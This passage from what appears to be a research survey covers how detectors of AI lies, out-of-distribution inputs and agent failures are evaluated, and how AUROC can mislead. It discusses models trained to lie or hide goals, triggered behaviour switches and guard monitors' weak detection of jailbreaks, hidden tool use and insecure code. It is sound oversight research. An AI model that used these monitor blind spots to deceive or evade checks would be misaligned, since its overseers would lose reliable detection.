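All these tests depend on labels that are hard to obtain. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false, and nobody can observe that belief directly. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and dropped questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: a clear statement earlier in the conversation, the model's answers when nothing pushes it to lie, or training in which it could succeed only by learning the fact.

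One of their tests used only multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint that pointed either to that answer or to a different one. An answer counted as a lie if the model switched to follow the hint, and as honest if it matched both the hint and the model's earlier answer. Each question supplied one lie and one honest answer, so a probe couldn't infer the label from the question's difficulty or topic. The best probes had AUROCs close to 1 on most of the larger models. The lie label is correct only if the model still believed its earlier answer after seeing the hint. If the hint persuaded the model, its new answer was a mistake and not a lie.

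Fine-tuning a model to hide something doesn't establish what it believes either. Al Zami and colleagues cite evidence from *Did you lie?* that many existing models of this kind don't believe what they are supposed to be denying. The mathematics model in the FIBS study may be an example. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the probe scored only 0.63 because the model didn't believe it had a hidden goal until an example appeared in the conversation. If so, some of its "lies" were honest. They also kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, and only the honest denials in which it didn't. This makes the labels more reliable, but the excluded cases may be harder for a probe.

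Good results on one kind of lie often don't carry over to another. In an experiment described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic had open-weight models produce their own lies in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to recognize them. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On kinds left out of the training data, the AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75, and larger models that were simply asked to judge the answer often did better. The detectors may have learned features of the particular settings, or the different kinds of lie may have little in common inside the model, and the difference in AUROC doesn't show which explanation is right.

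Controlled tests are limited in what they can show about strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to advance an aim of its own. Nearly all the lies in these studies exist because a researcher asked for them, assigned the model a character or trained it to lie. A model playing a medieval physician makes false statements without necessarily trying to deceive anyone, and von Klinski and colleagues count them as lies because a user would see the same false content either way. Matching prompts, models and wording can rule out specific shortcuts a detector might use on the lies in a test set, but it can't show that a lie a model tells for its own reasons would produce the same activations. Researchers have few confirmed examples of such lies to test.

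## Tests of out-of-distribution detectors with different comparison sets

In the usual test of an out-of-distribution detector, the source of the data is the label, whereas researchers who test lie detectors try to keep the label from being predictable from the prompt. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, describes the common practice of treating one entire dataset as familiar and several others, which share no classes with it, as unfamiliar. This fully confounds the label with the source by design, so any difference between the sources can raise the AUROC.

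One standard test for classifiers trained on the color photographs of CIFAR-10 uses the handwritten digits of MNIST as unfamiliar data. The digits are black and white, so a detector could separate the two sets by color alone. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) excluded two older test sets because obvious image artifacts made detection trivial. Tests on text have the same problem. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summarizer that receives a cooking recipe. A recipe differs from a news story in subject, layout, length and vocabulary, and a high AUROC wouldn't show which of these differences the detector used.

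Swapping one dataset for another usually introduces two kinds of change at once. A "semantic shift" introduces a new class. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has no correct answer for a picture of an airplane. A "covariate shift" changes only the appearance of the input, so if the same classifier is given a cartoon of a cat, "cat" is still correct.

### Near and far test sets

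Many benchmarks divide unfamiliar data into near and far. In the first version of OpenOOD, near sets contain new classes in a similar style, and far sets add an obvious change of style. The 1,000 classes of the ImageNet-1K photo collection are too diverse for a division by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how well detectors performed on them. "Far" therefore means easier for detectors, and the higher scores on far sets are partly a result of that definition. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that researchers still use the two terms differently.

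Near and far images face the same familiar ones, so a single AUROC for both is an average weighted by the mix. The first and last columns here are results that Zhang and colleagues report for an ImageNet-1K classifier, and the columns between them follow by arithmetic:

| Detector | Near only | 20% far | 50% far | 80% far | Far only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.852 |
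| ViM | 0.721 | 0.762 | 0.824 | 0.886 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.870 | 0.922 | 0.957 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest of the three, treats an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is low. ViM also uses the classifier's internal features, and ASH simplifies the activations near the end of the network before scoring them.

Increasing the share of far images from 20% to 80% raises ViM's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.886, although its AUROC on near images stays at 0.721. ViM overtakes MSP once far images make up about 35% of the unfamiliar data. ASH leads at every mix because it is the best of the three on both near and far images. Zhang and colleagues report near and far results separately, so the share of far images doesn't affect their rankings. But they average over datasets within each group, so NINCO's 5,879 near images count as much as SSB-hard's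 49,000.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar data

Some test sets meant to be out-of-distribution contain objects from the training classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets used with ImageNet-1K. Ignoring unclear cases, they found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 41.6% from SSB-hard, but only 4.9% from OpenImage-O. Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the ImageNet object is in the background. One photo of a flying fox also shows oranges, which are an ImageNet class. A strong classifier identified the oranges with high confidence, and this counted as a mistake, while a weaker one was scored as correct because it predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence.

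These errors limit the AUROC a detector can reach. If the mislabeled images score like other familiar images, a detector can rank them against familiar images no better than chance. On SSB-hard, even a perfect detector would then score 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. Wrong labels may therefore explain part of the gap between near and far results.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images and measured the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. On Species, this false positive rate fell by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. On Places, it fell by 19.6% and 26.3%. The contaminated sets had made both detectors look worse than they were, especially the better one. They also built NINCO, checking every image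 themselves. Papers that propose new detectors, such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), now use it.

### New classes without a new style

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to change the class of the images without changing their appearance. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, so both sets of images were collected by the same process. They compared nine detectors on 13 image classifiers. The table gives average AUROCs for five detectors. Max-Logit uses the classifier's highest raw score before it is converted to a probability, and KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images.

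| Detector | Familiar photos vs. OpenImage-O | Familiar photos vs. ImageNet-OOD | Familiar classes in new styles vs. ImageNet-OOD | Correct predictions vs. errors and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 | 0.869 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 | 0.825 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 | 0.810 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 | 0.550 |

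On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, ASH scores 0.055 higher than MSP. On ImageNet-OOD it scores 0.003 lower, and none of the nine detectors beats MSP by more than 0.009. The collection process may not explain the whole change, because Yang and colleagues also left all classes of living things out of ImageNet-OOD to avoid ambiguous labels, so the two sets also differ in subject.

The third column compares the two changes directly. The familiar images are known classes in unusual styles, and the unfamiliar images are ordinary photographs of new classes. A detector of new classes should score well above 0.5, but all five score below that. ViM gives the higher score to the restyled familiar image in 64% of pairs. Yang and colleagues also compared groups of restyled and new-class images that a separate network measured as equally far from the nearest ImageNet-1K photo. ViM and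 two other recent detectors still reacted more strongly to the change of style.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't require training. Yang and colleagues applied the detectors to five networks with random weights. No image is familiar to such a network, so the AUROC should have been about 0.5 for every comparison set. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors scored blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

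Zhang and colleagues instead added images of familiar classes with altered appearance to the familiar data. This lowered MSP's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.608 on near sets and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far sets. The combined data had 45,000 ordinary familiar images and about 50,000 altered ones, which implies an AUROC of about 0.47 for near images against the altered ones alone. This is close to the 0.480 that Yang and colleagues measured with different data.

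A detector can also fail when the unfamiliar images have the same style as the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and used the dogs from the same dataset as unfamiliar data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier wasn't trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two largely overlapped.

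Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scoring rule can fix this, because an unusual input is not the same as an input from another distribution. They illustrate the point with familiar data drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on the exact familiar distribution flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. A cruder detector that flags only high values does better, at 0.921. If the unfamiliar data are around −2 instead, the first detector still scores 0.855, but the second scores 0.079. A higher score on one comparison set may therefore mean only that the detector suits that set. Real features show a similar pattern, as those that best separated ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on two other sets.

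The scores from 2023 no longer reflect how well the best systems perform. Zhang and colleagues already found that DINOv2, an image model trained on far more data, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier on every comparison. But when Li and colleagues tested a very large version of DINOv2 on ImageNet-OOD, a classifier trained on its features with the correct labels for both sets still had an AUROC below 0.95.

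### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are often meant to catch a classifier's errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that most papers on the subject state this goal but then test whether a detector can tell two datasets apart. An input's dataset does not determine whether the classifier gets it right. A classifier may correctly identify a blurred dog from the unfamiliar dataset and misread an ordinary photo from the familiar one. The usual test rewards a detector for treating the misread photo as safe, because of the dataset it comes from.

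Zhang and colleagues added altered images to the familiar data. This lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it must have been right on only about 35% of the altered images. A detector that flags these images is usually right if it is meant to find the classifier's errors, but is making mistakes if it is meant to find new classes.

The last column of the table above gives Yang and colleagues' scores for detecting actual errors. The failures are images of new classes, which the classifier must get wrong, and the familiar photos it misclassified. The successes are the familiar photos it got right. MSP leads Max-Logit by 0.028 on this test, but Max-Logit led by 0.007 when every familiar photo counted as a success. The two detectors rank the new classes almost identically. Max-Logit's small lead came from giving safer scores to misclassified familiar photos, which an error detector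 should flag as risky.

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors more broadly, using six image collections with corrupted images, new varieties of known categories and new classes. They measured the error rate among the predictions a detector accepted at each threshold, then averaged over thresholds, so lower is better. No published method beat softmax baselines such as MSP across the whole range. Detectors designed for unfamiliar data had an advantage mainly on new classes far from the training data. For example, on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the average error rate with new varieties of known categories was 7.0% for MSP and 15.8% for Mahalanobis distance. With new classes from CIFAR-10, the rates were 23.8% and 21.9%, respectively.

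MSP can mistake a familiar image for an out-of-distribution one when the classifier is unsure which of two familiar labels applies. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photos that each contain several familiar objects with ImageNet-OOD, detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The multi-object photos are no less familiar than the rest of ImageNet, but each has more than one reasonable label.

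### Language models

For a language model, it is often unclear what counts as unfamiliar. As *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, training on broad web data has blurred the boundary. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got around this by training their own safety classifiers, called guard models, on a deliberately narrow set of conversations. They then tested the guard models on seven kinds of misbehavior that the set left out, and checked that length and complexity didn't give the answer away. They also included harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The table shows the share of conversations flagged, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar, safe ones:

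| Conversations | Guard model | Guard model plus Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven unsafe sets | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Adding the out-of-distribution detector helped on all seven unsafe sets. But the combined monitor flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation and hardly any of the insecure code. The reported false positive rate of 1% covers only familiar conversations. If one harmless conversation in 100 were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the overall false positive rate would be about 2%.

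Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add unusual but harmless conversations to the training data once they have checked them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and the monitor caught the same average share of unsafe conversations as before. This works well for changes that a developer has already seen, but the next unfamiliar language might also cause false positives. The result is also relevant to the claim in *Trust The Typical* (2026) that jailbreaks and similar attacks are by definition out-of-distribution, because even if every attack is unusual, most unusual conversations may be harmless.

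Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found a shortcut in an existing test and removed it. The test's models answer as well as they can when the prompt mentions Alice, and use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. The detector is trained only on Alice prompts and should flag when the model switches to the faulty rule, but it could succeed by detecting the unfamiliar name. Johnston et al. therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detector on names absent from its training data. On all but one dataset, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B was no higher than before, and in many cases it was much lower.

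After the change, the average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether the faulty rule leads to the same answer as the careful method. The AUROC was 0.790 on Mistral and 0.712 on Llama when the answers differed, and 0.828 and 0.750 when they agreed, even though the faulty rule did not change the answer in those cases. The detector was therefore responding to something about the role or the method rather than to wrong answers. This suits the researchers' purpose of noticing unusual processing, but it would mislead anyone who read the score as a sign of error.

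### When recognizing the source is the job

Defenders of the usual test can argue that people sometimes want to detect a changed source. A hospital that replaces a scanner needs to know that its images no longer resemble the training data, whether the detector responds to anatomy or pixel noise. The network in the mammography study that could distinguish US from UK exams would be useful for this, although it had learned nothing about cancer. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a dataset label is the natural target in anomaly detection when there is no classifier whose errors need catching.

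For this purpose, the usual AUROC may even understate a detector's usefulness, because a change of source affects many inputs. Suppose the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images are normally distributed with equal spread, and the AUROC for single images is only 0.60. The two means are then 0.36 standard deviations apart. An alarm based on the average score of 100 images, set to go off for 1% of familiar batches, would detect a complete change of source about 90% of the time. Researchers who make this defense should therefore test detectors on batches as well as on single images.

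The defense supports the claim that a detector can notice the particular change in the test. It doesn't support the claim that the detector can notice other changes, and the results on ImageNet-OOD show that a detector's lead can disappear when the comparison set changes. It also doesn't support claims that flagged inputs belong to new classes, that they are unsafe, or that the model has misjudged them.

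Even a team that only wants to detect shifts has to decide how to respond to them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that different shifts call for different responses, such as cleaning up a noisy image or discarding it. Li and colleagues say many users would prefer a model that works on images from a new scanner to one that only flags them. Improving detection can conflict with that goal. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images, it became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes with altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

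## Replayed decisions and the case for the pooled figure

People who use a detector usually have a mixture of easy and hard work from many sources, and they often apply one threshold to all of it. They rarely choose between a failed and a successful run of the same task. A difference between groups can therefore be useful information for them.

In the earlier example, an easy group and a hard group have failure rates of 10% and 90%. If a reviewer has time to check 50 of the 200 cases, the group-only detector would have them take all 50 from the hard group, and they would find about 45 failures. They would find about 42 with the example-level detector and about 49 with the best combination of group and score. The pooled AUROCs (0.90, 0.80 and 0.954) rank the three methods in the same order as the number of failures found, although the group-only detector cannot distinguish failures from successes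 within a group.

This defence requires test data with roughly the same mix of groups as the real traffic. The detector should also beat a blind baseline, or its users could get an equally good ranking without it.

### Recorded runs under a token budget

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the value of task-level information by replaying recorded runs of coding agents. A policy starts with a fixed budget of tokens and repeatedly picks a task. The replay draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, deducts the tokens it used and returns its recorded outcome. The policy can pick a task again until it is solved. The result is the number of tasks solved before the tokens run out.

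The researchers compared four ways of picking tasks:

- Round-robin takes the tasks in turn.
- A static ranking divides another model's success rate on each task by the task's average token cost, and starts with the highest value.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each task's success rate, draws a random value from each one, and picks the task with the highest value per token. If another model solved a task in s of n runs, the distribution starts as Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) on the Qwen3.6 and Laguna runs, and each new outcome updates it.
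- An oracle ranks tasks by the agent's own success rates, which a real user wouldn't know.

With 2 million tokens on the Qwen3.6 runs, round-robin solved 53.0 tasks on average, Thompson sampling 162.0, the static ranking 166.6 and the oracle 172.9. None of these policies used information from a run in progress. Some of the lead over round-robin may come from choosing tasks that need fewer tokens, since the other three policies use each task's average token count and round-robin does not. The other model's record was also unusually informative, with a correlation of 0.863 between the two models' success rates. On SWE-rebench, where the record came from a different setting, Thompson sampling solved 52.5 tasks without the record and 46.1 with it.

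The researchers then tested early stopping on 250 of the Laguna tasks, using their rebuilt version of Cho and colleagues' monitor after five turns. They tuned its thresholds on the other 250 tasks. Early stopping without allocation solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than allocation, depending on the budget, and did no better than round-robin. Adding early stopping to allocation reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, but every confidence interval included zero.

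The study simulated monitors with chosen within-task AUROCs to find out how good a monitor would have to be. On the Laguna runs, stopping began to improve on allocation alone at an AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens and about 0.84 with 10 million. If the monitor's errors fell mostly on harder tasks, it needed an AUROC of roughly 0.90 to 1.00. The study's early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, and it helped only at 25 million.

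A small calculation suggests why the budget matters. Suppose every run of a task uses the same number of tokens, and a perfect monitor stops each failing run after a tenth of them. The monitor then cuts the tokens needed per solution by 81% on a task the agent solves 10% of the time, but by only 9% on a task the agent solves 90% of the time. Allocation sends the agent to easy tasks first, so on a small budget there are few failing runs to stop. A larger budget also reaches harder tasks, where stopping saves more.

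### Which task and which model

In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found separate evidence for task-level information by replaying stored answers to problems in mathematics, code and formal proof. On the hardest set, a small model with an average of 16 attempts per problem solved 14.1% of them under round-robin. Thompson sampling raised this to 26.6% when it started from a related model's past results on the same problems. Without such a record, no policy beat round-robin by more than 0.3 percentage points.

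The record has to be fairly accurate to help. When Bae added noise to it, the gain from Thompson sampling disappeared once the record's rank correlation with the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Estimates based on the text of the problem had correlations of 0.05 to 0.46 on the hardest sets, which is near or below that level. On an easier set, where round-robin solved 91.0%, an imperfect record lowered the solve rate by 4.2 points because it steered attempts away from the few hard problems that remained.

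Bae's analysis also shows why a good ranking by risk may not be enough. If a user must assign attempts in advance, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving a problem with success rate p. This gain is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). After 15 attempts, one more adds 0.024 for a problem with a success rate of 1/16, about 0.001 for one with a rate of 0.001, and almost nothing for one with a rate of 1/2. The user therefore needs estimates of the success rates themselves, but AUROC measures only how well problems are ranked.

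Routing a task to another model may also fail to help, because a task that is hard for one model may be hard for all of them. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven models that each attempted the same 500 software issues once. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed an issue had a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Yet a router that used the issue's text to choose a model solved only 0.41 percentage points more issues than the best single model (95% confidence interval −1.83 to 2.85). About 45% of all failures were on issues that none of the seven models solved, so no router could have prevented them by choosing a different one of the seven.

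Sending every failure to one fixed second model gained 6.91 points, calculated with perfect knowledge of which attempts failed. Shi and Assunção attribute the gain to the second attempt, since the policy does not choose a model based on the issue. They measured solved issues, not cost, so sending easy issues to a cheaper model could still be worthwhile.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay can only return recorded outcomes, so if none of the ten recorded runs solved a task, no policy can solve it in the replay. Each run also starts from scratch, so a replay can't show what happens when an agent continues from an abandoned attempt or reacts to a warning. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also point out that their policies use average costs computed from the complete set of runs, which nobody has for a new task.

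Wang and colleagues found that whether a stop is worthwhile can depend on what follows it. They ran new attempts after alarms from a monitor set to stop about 25% of successful runs. The share of tasks solved rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when the new attempt could reuse the old one's code edits, but only to 66.8% when it started from scratch after the same alarms. Their user also has a different goal, since a team that needs a particular bug fixed can't replace it with an easier one, while a policy in the replay can skip a hard task without penalty.

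Live interventions can do damage that a replay would not show. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. On questions that require several steps of research, undoing actions reduced the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%, while that of GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%.

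To predict such outcomes, they define p as the agent's failure rate without intervention, r as the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d as the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of between four and five points. The largest gain in the pilot was 4.7 points, and the best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8. The critic's AUROC appears nowhere in the formula, though a better critic should lower d by interrupting fewer good runs. Vasudev and colleagues argue that the agent's ability to cope with interruptions matters more.

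### One threshold for two groups

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working alarm has to use one. Suppose the example-level detector's scores are 1.19 higher in the hard group, for both successes and failures. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the easy group's successes. It flags 32% of the hard group's successes, because their mean score is 1.19, only 0.455 standard deviations below the threshold.

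The table compares this threshold with three other rules. To rank all 200 cases by their probability of failure, the last rule adds 3.69 to the hard group's original scores.

| Rule | False alarms, easy | False alarms, hard | False alarms, all | Failures caught, easy | Failures caught, hard | Failures caught, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 5% in the easy group | 5% | 32% | 7.7% | 32% | 77% | 72% |
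| One threshold, 5% overall | 2.9% | 24% | 5% | 24% | 69% | 64% |
| Separate thresholds, 5% in each group | 5% | 5% | 5% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| One threshold on probability of failure, 5% overall | under 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 0.6% | 88% | 80% |

Three of the rules flag 5% of all successes, and the threshold on the probability of failure catches two and a half times as many failures as the separate thresholds. A user who cares only about the totals should choose the threshold on the probability of failure. But it flags half of the hard group's successes and misses nearly every failure in the easy group.

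The same conflict arises in lending and criminal justice. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that it is often best to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. If groups really differ in risk, their error rates will differ too, and forcing the rates to match means treating some low-risk people as high-risk or the reverse.

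They also warn about redlining, in which a bank estimates risk from an applicant's neighborhood and ignores income and credit history. Even when the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the applicants given a 10% risk default, the bank will refuse creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas. The group-only detector has the same flaw. Its scores of 0.1 and 0.9 match the two failure rates exactly, yet any threshold between them flags all ten of the hard group's successes.

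Evidence from real detectors is harder to interpret than the example. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a score computed from a model's activations and meant to show whether a text breaks a written rule. The score had an average AUROC of 0.728 on kinds of data left out of its calibration. When they used one threshold for all domains, meant to catch 95% of violations, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. They recommend keeping the score and resetting the threshold for each domain. However, if the scores of violating and compliant texts are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.728 implies a false positive rate of about 78% at that detection rate even with the ideal threshold, so the fixed threshold may not be the main problem.

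*HalluScan* (2026) applied thresholds tuned on some domains to others with very different failure rates. Models hallucinated in 93% of the scientific samples but only 2.5% of the commonsense ones. Thresholds tuned on domains with many hallucinations had an F1 score of 0.06 on the commonsense samples. Flagging every commonsense sample would give an F1 score of about 0.05, so the low score mostly reflects how rare hallucinations were in that domain, as the paper concludes.

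### Separate thresholds and unknown groups

Separate thresholds make most sense when a false alarm harms the person or system it concerns. An investigator who accuses a model of lying can't justify the accusation by pointing out that most models given the same prompt lie. Janes and Pepe make a similar argument in medicine, where a single PSA threshold would give far more false alarms among older men than among younger ones.

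To set such thresholds, a developer must know each case's stratum and have enough successes from that stratum. Estimating a 5% false positive rate takes at least 20 successes, and even then the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. A new software task has no recorded successes, so a developer can't set a separate threshold for it this way.

If the stratum is unknown at run time, the developer can choose a threshold strict enough for the worst stratum. In the example, this threshold is 2.835, which keeps false alarms at or below 5% in both groups. It catches 32% of the hard group's failures but only 5% of the easy group's. The developer can also predict the stratum from the input, but every case placed in the wrong stratum then gets the wrong threshold.

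A third approach is to compare each case with altered versions of itself, so that the shift cancels out. Yeats and colleagues did this with numerical answers. The approach works even if nobody knows which group a case belongs to.

### Measures that cross group boundaries

Researchers who study fairness have developed ways to measure these shifts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted to know whether classifiers of toxic comments give higher scores to comments that mention, for example, gay or Muslim people. They compare each subgroup with the remaining data, which they call the background, using three AUCs:

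- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value warns of false alarms in the subgroup.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value warns of missed cases in the subgroup.

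For the detector whose scores are 1.19 higher in the hard group, the three values for that group are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95, whatever the proportions of failures and successes.

All three AUCs can equal 1 even if the subgroup's scores are shifted, provided the shift is too small to put any harmless comment above a toxic one. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the Average Equality Gap, which compares the subgroup's toxic comments with other toxic comments, or its harmless comments with other harmless ones. The gap is the probability that the subgroup's comment has the higher score, minus one half. In the example, it is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for both failures and successes.

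In *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) define a cross-group measure called xAUC, the probability that a positive case from one group is ranked above a negative case from another. They also write the overall AUC as a weighted sum of within-group and cross-group terms, for any number of groups. Sudjianto and Liu published their decomposition six years later.

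They applied xAUC to a risk score trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The AUC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.737) than among white defendants (0.701). But the score ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who committed another violent offence only 60.4% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81.3%.

A well-made score can still have a gap of this kind. In the two-group example, ranking by probability of failure is the best ranking available, yet its BPSN AUC for the hard group is only 0.04. An easy case that fails will nearly always rank below a hard case that succeeds, because group membership predicts failure so strongly. Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect such differences wherever risk differs between groups. The cross-group figures show who bears the errors, but people still have to judge whether that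 is acceptable for the decision at hand.

### Metrics for particular decisions

The table gives a suitable metric for each decision. No single metric is best for comparing methods, since a detector that is good for review may be useless for stopping runs.

| Decision | What the user needs to know | Metric | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route: choose tasks to attempt | How likely the model is to solve each task | Pooled AUROC on new tasks in realistic proportions, then tasks solved per token | A blind baseline and round-robin |
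| Route: choose a model | Which model will do better on this task | Extra tasks solved on new runs | Always using the best single model |
| Review | Which of the waiting cases are most likely to be failures | Share of failures found among the cases that reviewers have time to check | Ranking by task, topic or length alone |
| Stop | Whether this run will fail when other runs of the task succeed | Within-task AUROC at a fixed turn, then recoveries and disruptions in a live trial | Spending the same tokens on other tasks, if the user can choose tasks |
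| Accuse | Whether this case stands out from honest cases produced under the same conditions | Detection rate at a low false positive rate set separately in each stratum | Honest cases from different strata, scored against each other |
| Compare methods | Whether a detector's lead comes from ranking groups or from ranking cases within them | Within-stratum and cross-stratum AUROC on the same examples | The metric for the decision that the detector will support |

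## How to estimate and report stratified results

To stratify an existing result, a researcher needs the detector's score, the failure label and the stratum for each test example. The calculation takes a few lines of code, but the researcher has to choose the weights, baseline and strata carefully, because each choice can change which detector looks better.

### From the decision to the reported figures

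1. Name the decision the detector will support, since it determines which comparisons matter.
2. Choose the strata before looking at any scores. Good candidates are facts that were settled before the model began to answer, such as the task, the topic, the data source, the prompt and the model.
3. Count the failures and successes in each stratum and multiply the two counts to get its pairs. The total, divided by all failure-success pairs in the test set, is w. State how many strata contain only one outcome.
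4. Compute the AUROC in each stratum and average the results with stated weights.
5. Report this average next to the pooled AUROC, w and the gap between the two AUROCs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend the combination in the last step. If the within figure weights strata by their pairs, then

gap = pooled − within = (1 − w) × (cross − within)

and a reader can work out the cross-stratum AUROC from the published figures. For their SWE-agent predictor that used ten turns, the report would give a pooled AUROC of 0.722, a within-task AUROC of 0.599, a gap of 0.123 and a w of about 0.025%, based on 885 strata with both outcomes.

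A small gap doesn't rule out confounding, because a shift in scores can help with some cross-stratum pairs and hurt with others.

### Four ways to weight the strata

Suppose two hallucination detectors face questions on three topics:

| Topic | Failures | Successes | Pairs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Geography | 5 | 195 | 975 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
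| Medicine | 45 | 5 | 225 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Detector B averages 0.70 whatever the weights. Detector A's average depends on them:

| Weight by | History | Geography | Medicine | Detector A | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 68% | 26% | 6% | 0.685 | B |
| Failures | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.660 | B |
| Stratum size | 29% | 57% | 14% | 0.786 | A |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.733 | A |

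Pair weights give the chance that a random same-topic pair is in the right order, and only they make the decomposition of the pooled AUROC exact. Failure weights give the chance that a random failure and a random success on the same topic are in the right order, and the covariate-adjusted ROC curve uses them too. Weighting by size suits a user whose traffic has the same mix of topics as the test. Equal weights suit a claim about topics in general, but geography's five failures then count as much as history's fifty.

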